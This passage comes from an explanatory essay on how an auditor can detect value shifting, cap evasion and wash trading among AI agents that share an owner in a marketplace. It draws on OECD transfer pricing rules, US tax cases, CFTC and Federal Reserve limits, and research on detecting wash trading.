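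Spending is a poor measure of contribution if B's cheap idea mattered more than A's expensive one. The method also needs reliable figures for both agents, which may have to come from Marlow itself. The OECD says that a lack of comparables is not enough to justify the method, although it can help with data or models that have no comparables. B's document processing is routine, so a share of A's profit would probably overpay B.

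The OECD recently offered a shortcut for routine distribution, called Amount B. RegFollower explains that it comes with a spreadsheet that calculates a return on sales from a few inputs. A marketplace could publish similar figures for its most standard services, which would save work but fit unusual sellers badly.

### The range for A and B

Over a month, A pays B 14 credits a batch for 200 batches. Five unrelated sellers process similar batches on the same terms for 8, 8.5, 9, 9.5 and 10 credits. The auditor can therefore use the first method, which produces a range of acceptable prices because independent sellers do not all charge the same. The OECD makes no adjustment for a price inside the range, and it discourages tax authorities from making minor adjustments. B's price is 40% above the highest of the five sellers' prices.

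Auditors often narrow the range to its middle half, called the interquartile range, which here runs from 8.5 to 9.5 with a median of 9. Compared with the median, A overpaid by 5 credits a batch, which moved 1,000 credits from A to B. As long as A still made a profit, the investor lost 40% of that, or 400 credits.

The figure of 1,000 credits depends on using the median. The OECD suggests a measure such as the median when the comparables may differ in ways nobody can identify or measure. If all five comparables are equally and highly reliable, Marlow could argue that any price in their range is acceptable. Measured from the top of that range, 10 credits, the shift is 800 credits and the investor's loss is 320. The auditor can therefore be more confident that A overpaid by at least 800 credits than that it overpaid by exactly 1,000.

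Countries disagree about how much of the range to use. DLA Piper (2019) found that most of the countries it reviewed did not prescribe the middle half, and that Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court had supported the full range. Canada also uses the full range, while countries such as India and Vietnam use a range narrower than the middle half, according to Crowe's *Taxpayers must adapt to arm's-length range's varying local rules*. A price of 14 is outside all of these ranges.

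How far a price falls outside the middle half of independent prices is much better evidence of self-dealing than the fact that it falls outside. The seller charging 10 credits is outside that range even though it is independent. In a large sample, about half of all innocent prices will be outside by definition. An auditor who treated every such price as suspicious would have a false-positive rate of about 50%, or 25% if the auditor looked only for overcharging.

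### If B delivers faster

Marlow might reply that B returns each batch in ten minutes, while the other sellers take a day. Delivery terms are an ordinary reason to adjust prices. If buyers in the market pay 4 credits extra for that speed, the auditor should add 4 to each of the five prices before comparing them with B's.

| | Same delivery time | B delivers faster |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sellers' prices | 8 to 10 | 12 to 14 |
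| Middle half | 8.5 to 9.5 | 12.5 to 13.5 |
| Median | 9 | 13 |
| Credits moved, using the full range as the test | 1,000 | 0 |
| Credits moved, using the middle half as the test | 1,000 | 200 |
| Investor's loss | 400 | 0 or 80 |

B's price now equals the highest adjusted price, so it needs no correction if the test uses the full range. It is still slightly above the middle half of the range, and an adjustment to the median would give the investor 80 credits. The full range seems the better test here, because the OECD recommends narrowing it only when there is a sizeable number of observations, and here there are only five. After the adjustments, B's price is hardly evidence of value shifting.

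Much therefore depends on whether the speed is worth 4 credits, which is 44% of the ordinary median price. The OECD warns that if a substantial adjustment is needed, the transactions may not be comparable, so it would be better to find independent sellers who also deliver in ten minutes. The auditor should also check the delivery times and whether A had any use for the speed, because independent buyers compare an offer with their realistic alternatives. If A regularly left the finished batches untouched until the next day, it could have bought the slower service for 9 credits and lost nothing.

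### Denser price records

Tax auditors often have to compare whole companies because they can rarely get data on individual transactions between strangers. An agent marketplace can record every sale. Reid and colleagues describe commercial pricing systems that respond to competitors' live prices many times a day, and advertising exchanges that complete auctions in milliseconds. With records of such rapid sales, the auditor could compare A's purchase with others made in the same minute, when market conditions were nearly identical.

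When prices change quickly, an owner also has more prices to choose from. Marlow could pick the day's highest price and claim that A and B agreed to it when the market was at that level. For commodities, the OECD lets a tax authority price the transaction as of the shipment date if a company has no reliable evidence of when it fixed the price. A marketplace can use the order time recorded in its own logs.

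More data also makes the full range less useful. Thousands of sales will include a few mistakes and extreme prices, and almost any price B charged would fall between them. The middle half of the prices is a better guide with that many sales than with five sellers.

The auditor must also check that the recorded price is what the buyer paid. *Diagon* (2026) describes a test market in which AI agents bid for each other's tasks. After delivery, the buyer reviews the work and pays between 50% and 100% of the winning bid. An agent could pay agents that share its owner in full and pay strangers half for equally good work, and the winning bids would look normal. To detect this, the auditor would have to compare both the final payments and the quality of the work.

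### Terms made for one buyer

An auditor may find few comparables in an agent market, even when there are many prices. In *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026), the seller's agent predicts what each buyer will pay, while the buyer's agent estimates what the purchase is worth and what the price reveals about the seller. Two strangers could therefore pay different prices for the same service at the same time. The best comparables for A would be buyers that a seller would expect to pay about as much as A, but the auditor may not know what the seller's agent based its prediction on.

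Some agents are also bad at buying. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites research in which negotiating agents differed widely in skill and sometimes overspent or made unreasonable deals. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises research finding that purchases also depend strongly on the underlying model. A might therefore overpay B because it overpays everyone. Checking A's purchases from unrelated sellers, or rerunning A with a different seller, would help auditors find out.

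Bundling can also make prices hard to compare, since B's 14 credits might cover storage and support as well as processing. If strangers sell the same bundle, the auditor can compare the prices. Otherwise the auditor can price each part and then, as the OECD recommends, check whether the total is also reasonable. Even if the price is fair, a stranger might have refused to buy storage it didn't need.

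### Favours and shared discounts

Marlow could also say that B repaid A later. Independent companies do sometimes exchange favours, such as a patent licence in return for know-how. If B gave A free storage worth 1,000 credits the following month, the investor may have lost nothing overall. If B gave the storage to C instead, Marlow recovered the value but the investor did not. The OECD thinks strangers would be very unlikely to agree to a general settling of accounts unless they could measure the benefits and had a contract in advance. The auditor should therefore ask for a record made before the first favour, because an explanation written after the auditor's questions is much weaker evidence.

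Agents that share an owner can shift value even when they do not trade with each other. In an OECD example, two subsidiaries of one group each need 5,000 widgets at $10 each. The supplier takes 5% off orders above 7,500, so an employee of the group orders all 10,000 for $95,000. The employee then has the supplier bill $50,000 to the subsidiary in a country with a 30% tax rate and $45,000 to the one in a country with a 10% rate.

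The first subsidiary paid what it would have paid alone, so an auditor who compares its price with strangers' prices finds nothing wrong. But the two orders earned the discount together, and the OECD would let the high-tax country reduce that subsidiary's expenses by $2,500, its half of the discount. Marlow could do the same by having A and C buy computing time jointly and giving C the whole discount. To catch this, the auditor has to check what siblings buy from outsiders as well as what they sell to each other.

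### Comparables that are secretly siblings

Sales between related companies do not count as comparables under the OECD guidelines, whether the companies belong to the group being examined or to another one. Tax auditors can often tell from company records whether two companies are related. In an agent market, the auditor may not know that two identities have the same owner.

Suppose Marlow has several more identities that the auditor has not linked to it, and they record three sales of document processing to each other at 14 credits each. When the auditor adds these to the five real prices, the top of the middle half rises from 9.5 to 14, and B's price passes the test. The median rises only from 9 to 9.75, so an auditor who also compared B's price with the median would still see a large gap. But Marlow could raise the median too by recording more sales, which would cost it only the marketplace's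 fees because it pays itself. The auditor therefore has to check whether a sale's buyer and seller have the same owner before using it as a comparable.

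## When nothing comparable exists: data, models and know-how

The auditor could price B's document processing because five unrelated parties sold something similar. Suppose A trains an existing language model further on thousands of contracts until it is unusually good at spotting risky clauses, then sells it to B for 1,000 credits. Nobody else sells a model like it. The model is an intangible, which means it is valuable but neither physical nor financial. Customer data, software and know-how are also intangibles.

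A is now the seller, so the auditor should worry about a price that is too low, which would reduce the profit the investor shares in.

### Why the usual methods struggle

Companies seldom sell the assets that give them a competitive advantage to unrelated companies. In *Facebook, Inc. & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025), the US Tax Court wrote that when an intangible asset is highly profitable, similar deals between unrelated companies "simply do not occur" in the ordinary course of business.

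Costs are not much help either. In Bloomberg Government's *Here's How Businesses Can Handle AI Content and Transfer Pricing* (2026), the tax adviser Dean Zerbe points out that an AI-made asset might cost almost nothing if an employee typed a prompt into a free chatbot, or a great deal if the company counts the training data, hardware and developers. He concludes that similar companies could set very different prices and have an argument for each.

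The auditor then usually has to forecast what the asset will earn each year and discount those earnings, because money that is distant or uncertain is worth less today. If B expects the model to earn 200 credits at the end of each year for five years, the model is worth about 758 credits at a discount rate of 10% and about 487 at 30%. The OECD warns that small changes in the rate can change the valuation a lot. The auditor also has to guess how long the asset will last, and a tuned model could be obsolete in a year.

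Marlow also knows far more than the auditor, because it has seen the model's test results and knows which customers are waiting for the model. The OECD's 2018 *Guidance for Tax Administrations* on hard-to-value intangibles describes a similar problem for tax authorities, who may have to check a company's valuation using only what the company tells them. The company may not have made a careful forecast at all, since it was not bargaining with anyone.

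### Who made the asset valuable

One of the OECD's answers is to ask who develops, enhances, maintains, protects and exploits the intangible, a test known as DEMPE. Pastore, Osborn and Giardelli (2026), in *AI Training Data and Transfer Pricing*, explain that tax authorities use it to check whether each company's share of the profit matches its contribution. They also warn that some authorities interpret the test in ways that conflict with American rules, so two countries may tax the same profit.

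In Marlow's case, A paid for the tuning, B's customers may improve the model by correcting its mistakes, and B earns money from it. If a single Marlow engineer maintains the model and guards the passwords, the auditor can learn little from those two tasks about which agent deserves the profit, but can still check whose budget paid the engineer.

A profit split, the last of the five pricing methods, can quantify these contributions. The OECD asks the auditor to identify each intangible and explain how it creates value, so a claim that B has "proprietary data" would be too vague.

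Software makes each agent's contribution easier to value in one respect, because the auditor may be able to remove one contribution and measure the effect. Suppose the untuned model would earn 100 credits a year. Agent A's tuning alone would raise that to 250, agent B's customer data alone would raise it to 200, and the two together raise it to 400. The tuning adds 150 credits if it comes first and 200 if it comes after the data, so its average contribution, known in game theory as its Shapley value, is 175. The data's is 125, and together they account for the extra 300 credits. This method is less arbitrary than splitting the profit in proportion to spending, but it doesn't show what two unrelated agents would have agreed to, since one of them might have had a better alternative.

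If B only runs the model on ordinary servers, it makes no unusual contribution, so it should earn what any hosting service earns, and the rest should go to A. The Tax Court rejected a profit split in the Facebook case mainly because it found that only the American parent had made an unusual contribution.

### Using later results as evidence

The OECD also has a rule for "hard-to-value intangibles". It covers a transfer if, at the time, no reliable comparables existed and the forecasts or other assumptions behind the price were highly uncertain. Common signs are an unfinished asset, a buyer who planned to use it in a new way, and payment in a single lump sum.

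For these assets, a tax authority may treat later results as presumptive evidence about the original price. If the asset earns far more or far less than the company forecast, the authority may presume that the forecast was unsound, and the company has to explain the gap. The OECD lists four situations in which the rule does not apply:

- The company produces its original forecast, including how it allowed for risk. It also shows that the gap came from events it could not have foreseen, or from chance outcomes whose probability it had estimated fairly.
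- The tax authorities of the countries involved had agreed on the pricing in advance.
- The gap would change the original price by no more than 20%.
- Five years have passed since the year the asset first earned money from outsiders, and income in that period stayed within 20% of the forecast.

The 2018 guidance gives the example of a drug patent that one company sells to an affiliate for 700. The parties expected sales to begin in the sixth year, but trials finished early and sales began in the third. The seller cannot show that it considered this possibility or that nobody could have foreseen it. If a proper allowance for early sales would have raised the price to 1,000, the tax authority can add 300 to the seller's profit. If it would have raised the price only to 800, the increase is about 14%, which is too small for the authority to be allowed to adjust the price.

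The authority does not simply use the drug's later earnings in either case. The OECD calls it incorrect to revise a valuation based on actual income without considering how likely that income seemed at the time of the sale.

### A model that beats its forecast

A's sale to B shows how much difference this makes. Marlow forecast that the tuned model would earn 200 credits a year for five years, and set the price at the full 1,000. A real buyer would want to keep some of the income, but charging the full amount and ignoring discounting from here on keeps the arithmetic simple. After the sale, the model earns 500 credits a year, or 2,500 in total.

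Measured by hindsight alone, A should have charged 1,500 credits more, and the investor lost 40% of that, or 600. Under the OECD's rule, the 2,500 only puts Marlow under a duty to explain. Income was 150% above forecast, so the five-year exemption is no help. Whether Marlow can rebut the presumption depends on what it produces:

| Marlow's evidence | Does it clear Marlow? |
|---|---|
| A dated forecast with its assumptions, and proof that demand jumped because the main rival unexpectedly closed | Yes, if the closure accounts for the gap |
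| A dated forecast giving a one-in-five chance of 500 a year and a four-in-five chance of 125, backed by the results of earlier models | Yes, because the average is 200 and the good outcome was already in the price |
| A forecast that Marlow wrote after the auditor's first question | No, because it does not show what Marlow expected at the time |
| A note that the model's success was "impossible to predict" | No, because uncertainty does not explain why the price ignored the chance of success |
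| A dated forecast of 200, when trials the week before had earned at a rate of 450 a year | No, because Marlow left out information it had |

If the auditor finds those trial results, the next step is to estimate the price a careful seller would have set after seeing them. If the results justified a 60% chance that the model would earn 500 credits a year and a 40% chance that it would earn 200, the model was worth 0.6 × 2,500 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 1,900 credits. A sold it for 1,000, which was 900 too little, and the investor lost 360.

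If the higher income has probability *p*, the price is 1,000 + 1,500*p*. This stays within the 20% exemption, which ends at 1,200 credits, if *p* is at most about 13%. So the same 500 credits a year could lead to no correction or to a correction of 900 credits, depending on what Marlow had reason to believe on the day of the sale. The auditor should therefore ask for the test logs and the plans Marlow used for its own budgeting, since Marlow had less reason to distort those.

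### Is hindsight fair?

One objection to basing a price on later profits is that strangers would have set the price without knowing those profits, so the result is not an arm's-length price. This is a serious problem if auditors look only at successes. Suppose A sells B five models for 1,000 credits each, and each has the one-in-five chance of earning 500 a year described above. On average, one model earns 2,500 and the other four earn 625 each, for a total of 5,000. B paid the same amount, so the prices were fair. An auditor who corrected only the successful sale would raise its price to 2,500, and A would collect 6,500 credits for models that earned 5,000.

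The OECD replies that it uses later results to test the original forecast, not to replace it. Strangers also protect themselves against uncertainty by signing shorter contracts, paying a royalty that depends on sales, or agreeing on further payments if the product reaches certain milestones. If strangers in the same position would have included such a clause, the OECD lets the tax authority price the deal as though it were there. A marketplace can usually count each use of a model, so an auditor can fairly ask why Marlow chose a lump sum. Still, some strangers knowingly accept the risk of a fixed price.

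These replies work less well for the American rule. Since 1986, US law has required the income from transferring an intangible to be "commensurate with the income attributable to the intangible". The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can use this standard to make "periodic adjustments" in later years. According to Pastore and colleagues, the IRS appears to treat actual profits as decisive in a memo from early 2025, even if nobody could have foreseen them. That goes well beyond asking a company to explain its forecast. The argument for this approach is that companies control the evidence about what was foreseeable, so they may be able to manufacture a rebuttal too easily.

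Because agents may make many such sales, an auditor can also compare the estimates with the results. Suppose A sells B five models, and Marlow estimates that each has a one-in-five chance of success. If all five succeed, either the estimates were too low or a 1-in-3,125 event happened. That figure assumes the successes were independent, so the auditor would need to rule out a shared cause, such as a surge in demand for contract reviews that could lift all five models. The auditor should also count the models that failed and the ones A kept, in case Marlow moved a model to B only once it looked promising.

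### Amazon and Facebook

Two American court cases show how far apart the two sides' valuations can be. In both, an American company shared the cost of future development with a European subsidiary, which first had to pay for the existing technology and other intangibles. The two sides disputed the size of that payment.

| | Amazon | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Company's figure | $255 million | $6.3 billion |
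| IRS's figure at trial | $3.468 billion | $19.945 billion |
| Tax Court's figure | About $779 million (2017) | About $7.786 billion (2025), subject to a final calculation |

Amazon moved its European business under a new company in Luxembourg in 2005 and 2006. It valued its website technology, trademarks and customer information separately. The IRS instead valued nearly the whole European business from its expected cash flows, so its figure also included things like the experience of Amazon's staff and its "culture of innovation". After a six-week trial with thirty expert witnesses, the Tax Court largely accepted Amazon's approach but set a value roughly three times Amazon's.

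The appeals court agreed in *Amazon.com Inc. et al. v. Commissioner* (2019). It found the regulations' definition of an intangible ambiguous, but concluded from their drafting history that they covered only assets a company could transfer independently of the business. Amazon won under old rules, and as Tax Notes points out, the opinion's first footnote indicates that the government would have won under regulations issued in 2009 or a law passed in 2017. The 2017 law added goodwill and "workforce in place" to the list of intangibles.

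Facebook's deal with its Irish subsidiary dated from 2010, so the 2009 regulations applied. These allow an "income method", which sets the payment the subsidiary owes as its expected earnings under the deal minus what it would earn if it licensed the technology instead. The Tax Court upheld the regulations and accepted this method, but found that the IRS had used unreliable inputs. With corrected inputs, the payment was $1.5 billion above Facebook's figure, compared with the $13.6 billion above it that the IRS had wanted.

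For one input, the IRS's expert assumed that the Irish company should earn an 8% mark-up on the cost of selling advertisements, because other Facebook subsidiaries earned 8%. But Facebook had set that rate itself and had guaranteed those subsidiaries against losses, while the Irish company bore its own risks. The court instead used 13.9%, the median for independent advertising and marketing companies.

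Facebook's valuation was also inconsistent. Its main expert put the assets at $8.6 billion in a first report, $8.0 billion in a second and $5.9 billion at trial. The judge used the experts' testimony but wrote that she was very skeptical of it.

Both sides used later events as evidence. Facebook argued that its struggle to build a phone app showed the shift to mobile phones had been a real risk in 2010. The IRS replied that Facebook had gone on to become one of the world's most valuable companies. In an approach close to the OECD's, the court considered such evidence only to judge what was reasonable to expect in 2010, and gave less weight to events further from that year.

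The $7.786 billion figure came from an interactive spreadsheet. The court admitted it did not fully understand how the spreadsheet worked, so it left the exact sum for later. Meta and the IRS were still arguing over the calculation in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Meta, IRS Spar Over Proposed Transfer Pricing Models in Tax Case* (2025).

By then the IRS had turned to periodic adjustments. In December 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent, challenged $15.95 billion in taxes and penalties for 2017 to 2019. TaxProf Blog's *Meta Contests $16 Billion in Deficiencies in U.S. Tax Court* (2025) reports its two main arguments, that the earlier case bars the adjustments and that they violate the arm's-length standard. *IRS Says Meta Pricing Adjustments Not Barred By Prior Ruling* (Moses, 2026) reports that the IRS disputes the first argument. Meta replies that the agency wants to value the same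 assets twice, according to Law360's *Meta Says IRS Seeks 'Do-Over' Of Facebook Case*.

The Tax Court does not appear to have ruled yet. Its decision could settle whether American authorities may use the stronger form of hindsight. TaxProf Blog's *Facebook Decision Enables IRS to Seek Commensurate With Income Enforcement Against Meta* (2025) suggested that an adjustment against Meta could be the first of its kind since Congress passed the commensurate-with-income rule in 1986.

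A marketplace can avoid some of this by deciding in advance whether to value a transferred bundle item by item or as a whole, and how it will use later results. Without a rule, Marlow and the investor could both cite respectable methods and still reach valuations as far apart as Facebook's and the IRS's.

### What agents pass on without an invoice

Amazon and Facebook at least had contracts and a stated price. Agents with the same owner can pass each other valuable things by copying a file, and no payment would appear in either agent's accounts. A might give C its prompts (the written instructions that guide it), its memory (notes stored from earlier jobs), customer data, or a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does).

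The auditor can look for these transfers in storage logs, shared folders and files that match exactly, but these checks will miss some. Pastore and colleagues point out that data can change a model without being downloaded. C could train on A's customer records while they stay on A's server, and take away only the improved weights.

Most of what the auditor finds will not be worth pricing, such as a prompt that anyone could write in an hour and a stranger would pay little for. For something more valuable, the auditor may be able to estimate a minimum and maximum price without a comparable sale. The seller would want at least what the transfer costs it, and the buyer would pay no more than its gain from the transfer or the cost of getting the same thing elsewhere, whichever is lower.

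Suppose A gives C a library of annotated contracts. A expects to lose 100 credits of business as a result, while C expects to gain 900 but could build its own library for 600. Strangers would have agreed on a price between 100 and 600 credits. Since C paid nothing, the investor lost between 40 and 240 credits. The transfer was not at arm's length, because a stranger would have charged C at least 100 credits.

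The lower limit may often be close to zero, because A still has the library after sharing it. Pastore and colleagues note that many users can train on the same data without using it up. A still lost a chance to bargain, because strangers rarely give away something the other side would pay 600 credits for, so Marlow would be wrong to argue that A lost nothing. The value of that chance is uncertain, so the auditor should report the range and not its midpoint.

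### Is sharing an agent a service or a transfer?

A could let B use its tuned model instead of giving B a copy. Tax advisers are debating whether sharing an AI agent between affiliates is a service or an intellectual property transaction, according to Mayer Brown's *Companies Sharing of AI Agents Risks More Tax Fights* (2026). Pastore, a partner at the firm, suggests relying on existing US rules for cloud computing and digital content until AI-specific guidance arrives.

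Under those rules, how a company delivers something can matter as much as what it delivers. If a European subsidiary lets its American parent use data on the subsidiary's own servers, the arrangement may count as a cloud transaction, which is always a service. If the subsidiary sends a copy, the parent may have bought or licensed an intangible, or perhaps just a copy, which tax law would treat like a physical product. Pastore and colleagues add that a model trained on the data retains something from it, so even access without a download might count as taking the data away.

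The classification shouldn't change the price in theory, because the economic value is the same, but it changes what the tax authority can do. Periodic adjustments and the OECD's hard-to-value rule apply to intangibles and not to genuine services, and companies can charge for some routine services at cost. A company with a valuable model therefore has a reason to call its transfer a service, although the IRS may look for an intangible within it.

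International Tax Review's *Digital services in the spotlight* describes the same choice for generative AI tools. Affiliates that use a tool may owe a licence fee if it is a valuable intangible, but a simpler charge may be enough if it is routine software. The affiliates may also be due compensation for the data they feed into the tool, unless collecting data is just part of their normal work.

Marlow's auditor should ask what B could still do with the model if A cut off its access, and does not have to settle the tax question to do so. If the answer is nothing, B was buying a service, and the auditor can compare the fee with what unrelated customers pay to use similar models. If B kept a copy, or used A's answers to train its own model, it also received something lasting. For example, Marlow might have recorded only a fee of 20 credits a month for six months, or 120 in total. If B ended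 up with a model that would have cost it 600 credits to build, the auditor would have to price that model too.

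## Finding limits evaded by splitting or circulating activity

To detect that Marlow's agents had together bought more computing time than the marketplace allows, the auditor needs to aggregate their purchases and compare the owner's total with the cap. Price tests would not reveal the excess.

### Adding up without counting twice

Suppose the marketplace changes its rule so that an owner may buy at most 1,000 credits' worth of computing time a day. One Monday, each of Marlow's four agents reports buying 400 credits' worth, for a total of 1,600. But A bought 150 of its 400 from B, which had bought that computing time from an outsider, so both agents' reports include the same 150.

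| Agent | Reported purchases | Bought from siblings | Bought from outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 150 | 250 |
| B | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| C | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| D | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Total | 1,600 | 150 | 1,450 |

Marlow exceeded the cap by 450 credits. An auditor who simply added the four reports would have put the excess at 600. Cancelling transfers between siblings before applying a limit is a form of netting.

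Netting can also hide purchases if the agents count differently. Suppose B reports 400 because it counts only what it kept after passing 150 to A. B bought 550 from outsiders, so the true total is 1,600, and subtracting the 150 that A received would understate the breach. The auditor should therefore cancel a transfer only after finding the outside purchase that supplied it and checking that the sender's report includes that purchase.

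The total also depends on whether the auditor has linked the right agents to Marlow. If any one of the four belongs to someone else, the other three still bought more than 1,000 credits' worth from outsiders. If the auditor is wrong about two of them, there is no breach. Reporting this margin for error alongside the total is useful because some links will be much better supported than others.

Owners can split purchases over time as well as between accounts. Marlow could buy 1,000 credits' worth just before midnight and another 1,000 just after. That stays within a cap per calendar day but breaks the same cap applied to any 24-hour period.

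### Whose positions count together

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) limits how many contracts one trader may hold in certain commodities, to prevent anyone from cornering the market. CFTC Rule 150.4 requires traders to combine the positions in every account whose trading they control and every account in which they own 10% or more. People who trade under an agreement with each other, even an unspoken one, count as a single trader.

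Either ownership or control is enough here to require a firm to count another entity's position toward its own limit. An owner of 10% must count the whole position rather than a tenth of it. Suppose the limit is 1,200 contracts. A firm holds 700 itself and owns 10% of a fund that holds another 600. The firm's total is 1,300, which is over the limit, even though its economic share of the fund's contracts is only 60.

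This would be harsh on passive investors, so the rule exempts owners who trade separately from the company they own. Neither side may know the other's trading decisions, and each must use an independently developed trading system. They must have written procedures to keep their trading data apart. They may not share staff who control trading, or share a risk system that reveals one side's trades to the other.

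Those conditions would suit agents fairly well, since an auditor can check for shared instructions, memory and data access. But whether a marketplace should offer the exemption depends on what its limit is for. Separate decisions make it harder to corner a market, but they don't help other buyers when the marketplace is rationing scarce computing time, because four independent agents use as much of it as four coordinated ones.

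### Limits on amount and limits on price

Sections 23A and 23B of the US Federal Reserve Act regulate a bank's dealings with its affiliates, such as its parent company and the parent's other subsidiaries, to stop the bank from propping up or enriching them. Owning 25% of a class of a company's voting shares counts as control, as do some other kinds of influence.

Section 23A limits a bank's loans to any one affiliate, together with its purchases of the affiliate's assets and certain other dealings, to 10% of the bank's capital and surplus. The limit for all affiliates together is 20%. Section 23B requires the terms of deals with affiliates to be at least as good for the bank as those of comparable deals with unrelated companies. If there are no comparable deals, the terms must be ones the bank would in good faith offer an unrelated company.

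The law needs both a limit on amount and a requirement to deal at market prices. For example, if a bank with $1 billion in capital and surplus lends $300 million to a sister company at the market interest rate, the price is fine, but the loan is three times the limit for one affiliate and could cripple the bank if the sister company fails. If the bank instead pays the sister company $60 million for assets worth $40 million, the purchase is well within the limit on amount but gives away $20 million.

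Marlow's investor faces both risks. A could prepay B for a year's document processing at the market price of 9 credits a batch, then lose the money if Marlow shut B down. Capping how much A may owe its siblings or prepay them would contain that loss. But A could still buy a few batches at 14 credits without exceeding the cap, and only a price test would catch that overpayment.

Section 23A also treats a bank's loan to an outsider as a loan to an affiliate if the money ends up with the affiliate. An auditor of AI agents needs a similar rule, because an owner can send a payment through several accounts before it comes back.

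### Trades that go round in a circle

An owner can make its activity look smaller by splitting it or larger by trading in a circle. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma et al., 2026) describes wash trading as buying and selling to inflate recorded volume without taking a net position. US law prohibits wash trading in securities. Agents that share an owner could similarly hire each other to appear popular in a marketplace's ranking.

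To find loops, the auditor draws a graph in which each account is a point and each sale is an arrow from seller to buyer. *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges* (2021) starts with groups of accounts that repeatedly trade in circles. These groups are strongly connected components, meaning that following the arrows can lead from any account to any other. The method then adds up each account's purchases and sales of a single token within a time window. If every account ends up with roughly as much of the token as it started with, the trades count as wash trades. The test needs a margin for error because wash traders may vary the amounts to be less obvious.

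Suppose A pays B 100 credits, B pays C 98, and C pays A 101. The marketplace records 299 credits of sales, but A gains 1 credit, B gains 2 and C loses 3. No account's balance changes by more than 3% of what it paid out.

For tokens this is strong evidence, because the token and the money both come back. It is weaker for services. A law firm might buy software from a company that buys legal advice from the firm, and both might need what they bought. The auditor would have to check whether A, B and C did any work for each other and whether anyone used it.

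Auditors can find more by checking net positions than by looking for loops. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025) used three tests to look for wash trading in meme coins, which are cryptocurrencies based on internet jokes. About 75% of the activity it found showed up only in the test for traders who bought and sold without taking market risk, while only 4% showed up solely in the test for the same addresses being on both sides of nearly all the volume.

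Agents can complete a loop outside the market. B might return A's money through a private transfer, so that the sales records show a single ordinary purchase. *Beyond the Surface* (2023) looked for such loops in trades of NFTs, which are digital collectibles, by combining the graph of sales with a graph of other links between the same accounts on the Ethereum blockchain. Combining the graphs revealed many more suspicious cases. This is another reason to establish common ownership before looking for circular trade.

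### How much of Polymarket's volume was real?

Sirolly and colleagues developed their test on Polymarket, a site where people bet on an event by trading shares that pay out if it happens. Honest market makers, who buy and sell all day to earn the small gap between buying and selling prices, also tend to finish with no position, so the test looks at whom each account trades with.

*Whether Is Not When* (2026) uses the same test and sets out the calculation. Each account starts with a score between 0 and 1, which is the share of its trading that took place in markets where it closed its position. The account's next score is the average of this starting score and its trading partners' current scores, weighted by how much it traded with each. The calculation repeats until the scores settle:

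x ← ½(x⁰ + Bx)

Here x⁰ is the list of starting scores, x is the list of current ones and B contains the weights.

Two accounts that trade only with each other and always close their positions start with a score of 1 and stay there. A market maker that closes its positions also starts at 1. But suppose it trades only with customers who buy and hold, and who trade only with it. These customers start at 0. Each customer's score settles at half the market maker's, and the market maker's settles at the average of 1 and a customer's score, so the market maker ends at 2/3 and each customer at 1/3. A threshold between 2/3 and 1 would flag the wash traders and clear the market maker. Trades between two flagged accounts then count as wash trades.

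Sirolly and colleagues estimate that suspicious trading began to rise in July 2024 and peaked at nearly 60% of Polymarket's volume that December. They stressed that these figures are not definitive, according to Fortune (2025).

Other researchers have used simpler tests on the same site. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) counts only trades an account makes with itself and trades in which two accounts swap maker and taker roles within 128 blockchain blocks (a few minutes). *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) looks for closed loops of up to five steps within a month.

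| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* | Self-trades and quick reversals in 600 markets | Median 0.97%, maximum 22.2% |
| *Polymarket-v1 Database* | Loops of up to five steps | Zero to four decimal places in its comparison of categories, with variation over time |
| *Whether Is Not When* | Trades between accounts with high network scores, in the markets it studied | 13.8% of shares traded |
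| Sirolly and colleagues | Trades between accounts with high network scores | Nearly 60% of volume at the peak |

These results cover different markets and periods, so they do not directly contradict each other. The test for quick reversals is also designed to give a lower bound, and it misses larger loops. Still, an auditor who quoted only one of these figures could make Polymarket look almost free of wash trading or mostly fake. *Polymarket-v1 Database* warns that nobody has independently checked its loop test against confirmed wash trades. Without confirmed cases, it is hard to know how many honest trades any of these tests would flag.

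High volume can also have an innocent cause. In September 2026 Kalshi (2026), which runs another prediction market, denied rumours of wash trading on its platform for perpetuals, which are futures contracts with no expiry date. It pointed to its liquidity incentives, rewards for helping to keep a market active. A marketplace that pays agents to trade should expect a lot of trading that would make little sense without the payments.

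Outsiders can run these tests on Polymarket because its trades are on a public blockchain. *Detecting unusual trading patterns on cryptocurrency exchanges by means of complexity measures* (2026) explains that detection on centralised cryptocurrency exchanges has to rely on indirect statistical signs. Outside auditors would also have to rely on such signs in an agent marketplace that keeps its account records private.

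### Learning the patterns from known cases

An auditor can train a model on past cases instead of specifying a suspicious pattern in advance. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this in *TED* with data from two Chinese tax bureaus. Their graph for one bureau has 112,015 points representing companies, people, goods and events, connected by six kinds of link, such as investments and sales.

TED focuses on patterns that tax officers helped design, such as two companies trading with each other when the same person has invested in both. Companies connected to a known tax evader through these patterns were far more likely to be evaders than companies connected through ordinary links. The model learns how much weight to give each example of a pattern, and then each type of pattern. The useful patterns differed between the two bureaus, so a marketplace could not simply copy the weights.

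Xu and colleagues report F1 scores of about 95% and 93% for the two datasets when evaders made up half of the labelled training companies. An F1 score is high only if a model catches most evaders and most of the companies it flags are evaders. The scores fell to about 92% and 76% when evaders made up only 10% of the training companies.

The companies used for testing may have made the task easier than a real audit. About half of those in the second dataset seem to have been evaders, since rival methods that cleared almost every company were right about half the time. If only 1% of 10,000 companies were evaders, and TED misjudged 7% of the evaders and 7% of the rest, it would produce about 93 correct flags and 693 false ones. TED would still help an auditor choose which companies to examine, but most of those it flagged would be innocent.

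A new agent marketplace would also have few confirmed cases to learn from. It could start with the simplest patterns, such as two agents with the same owner that trade heavily with each other, and add labels as investigations finish.

### Agents that hire each other

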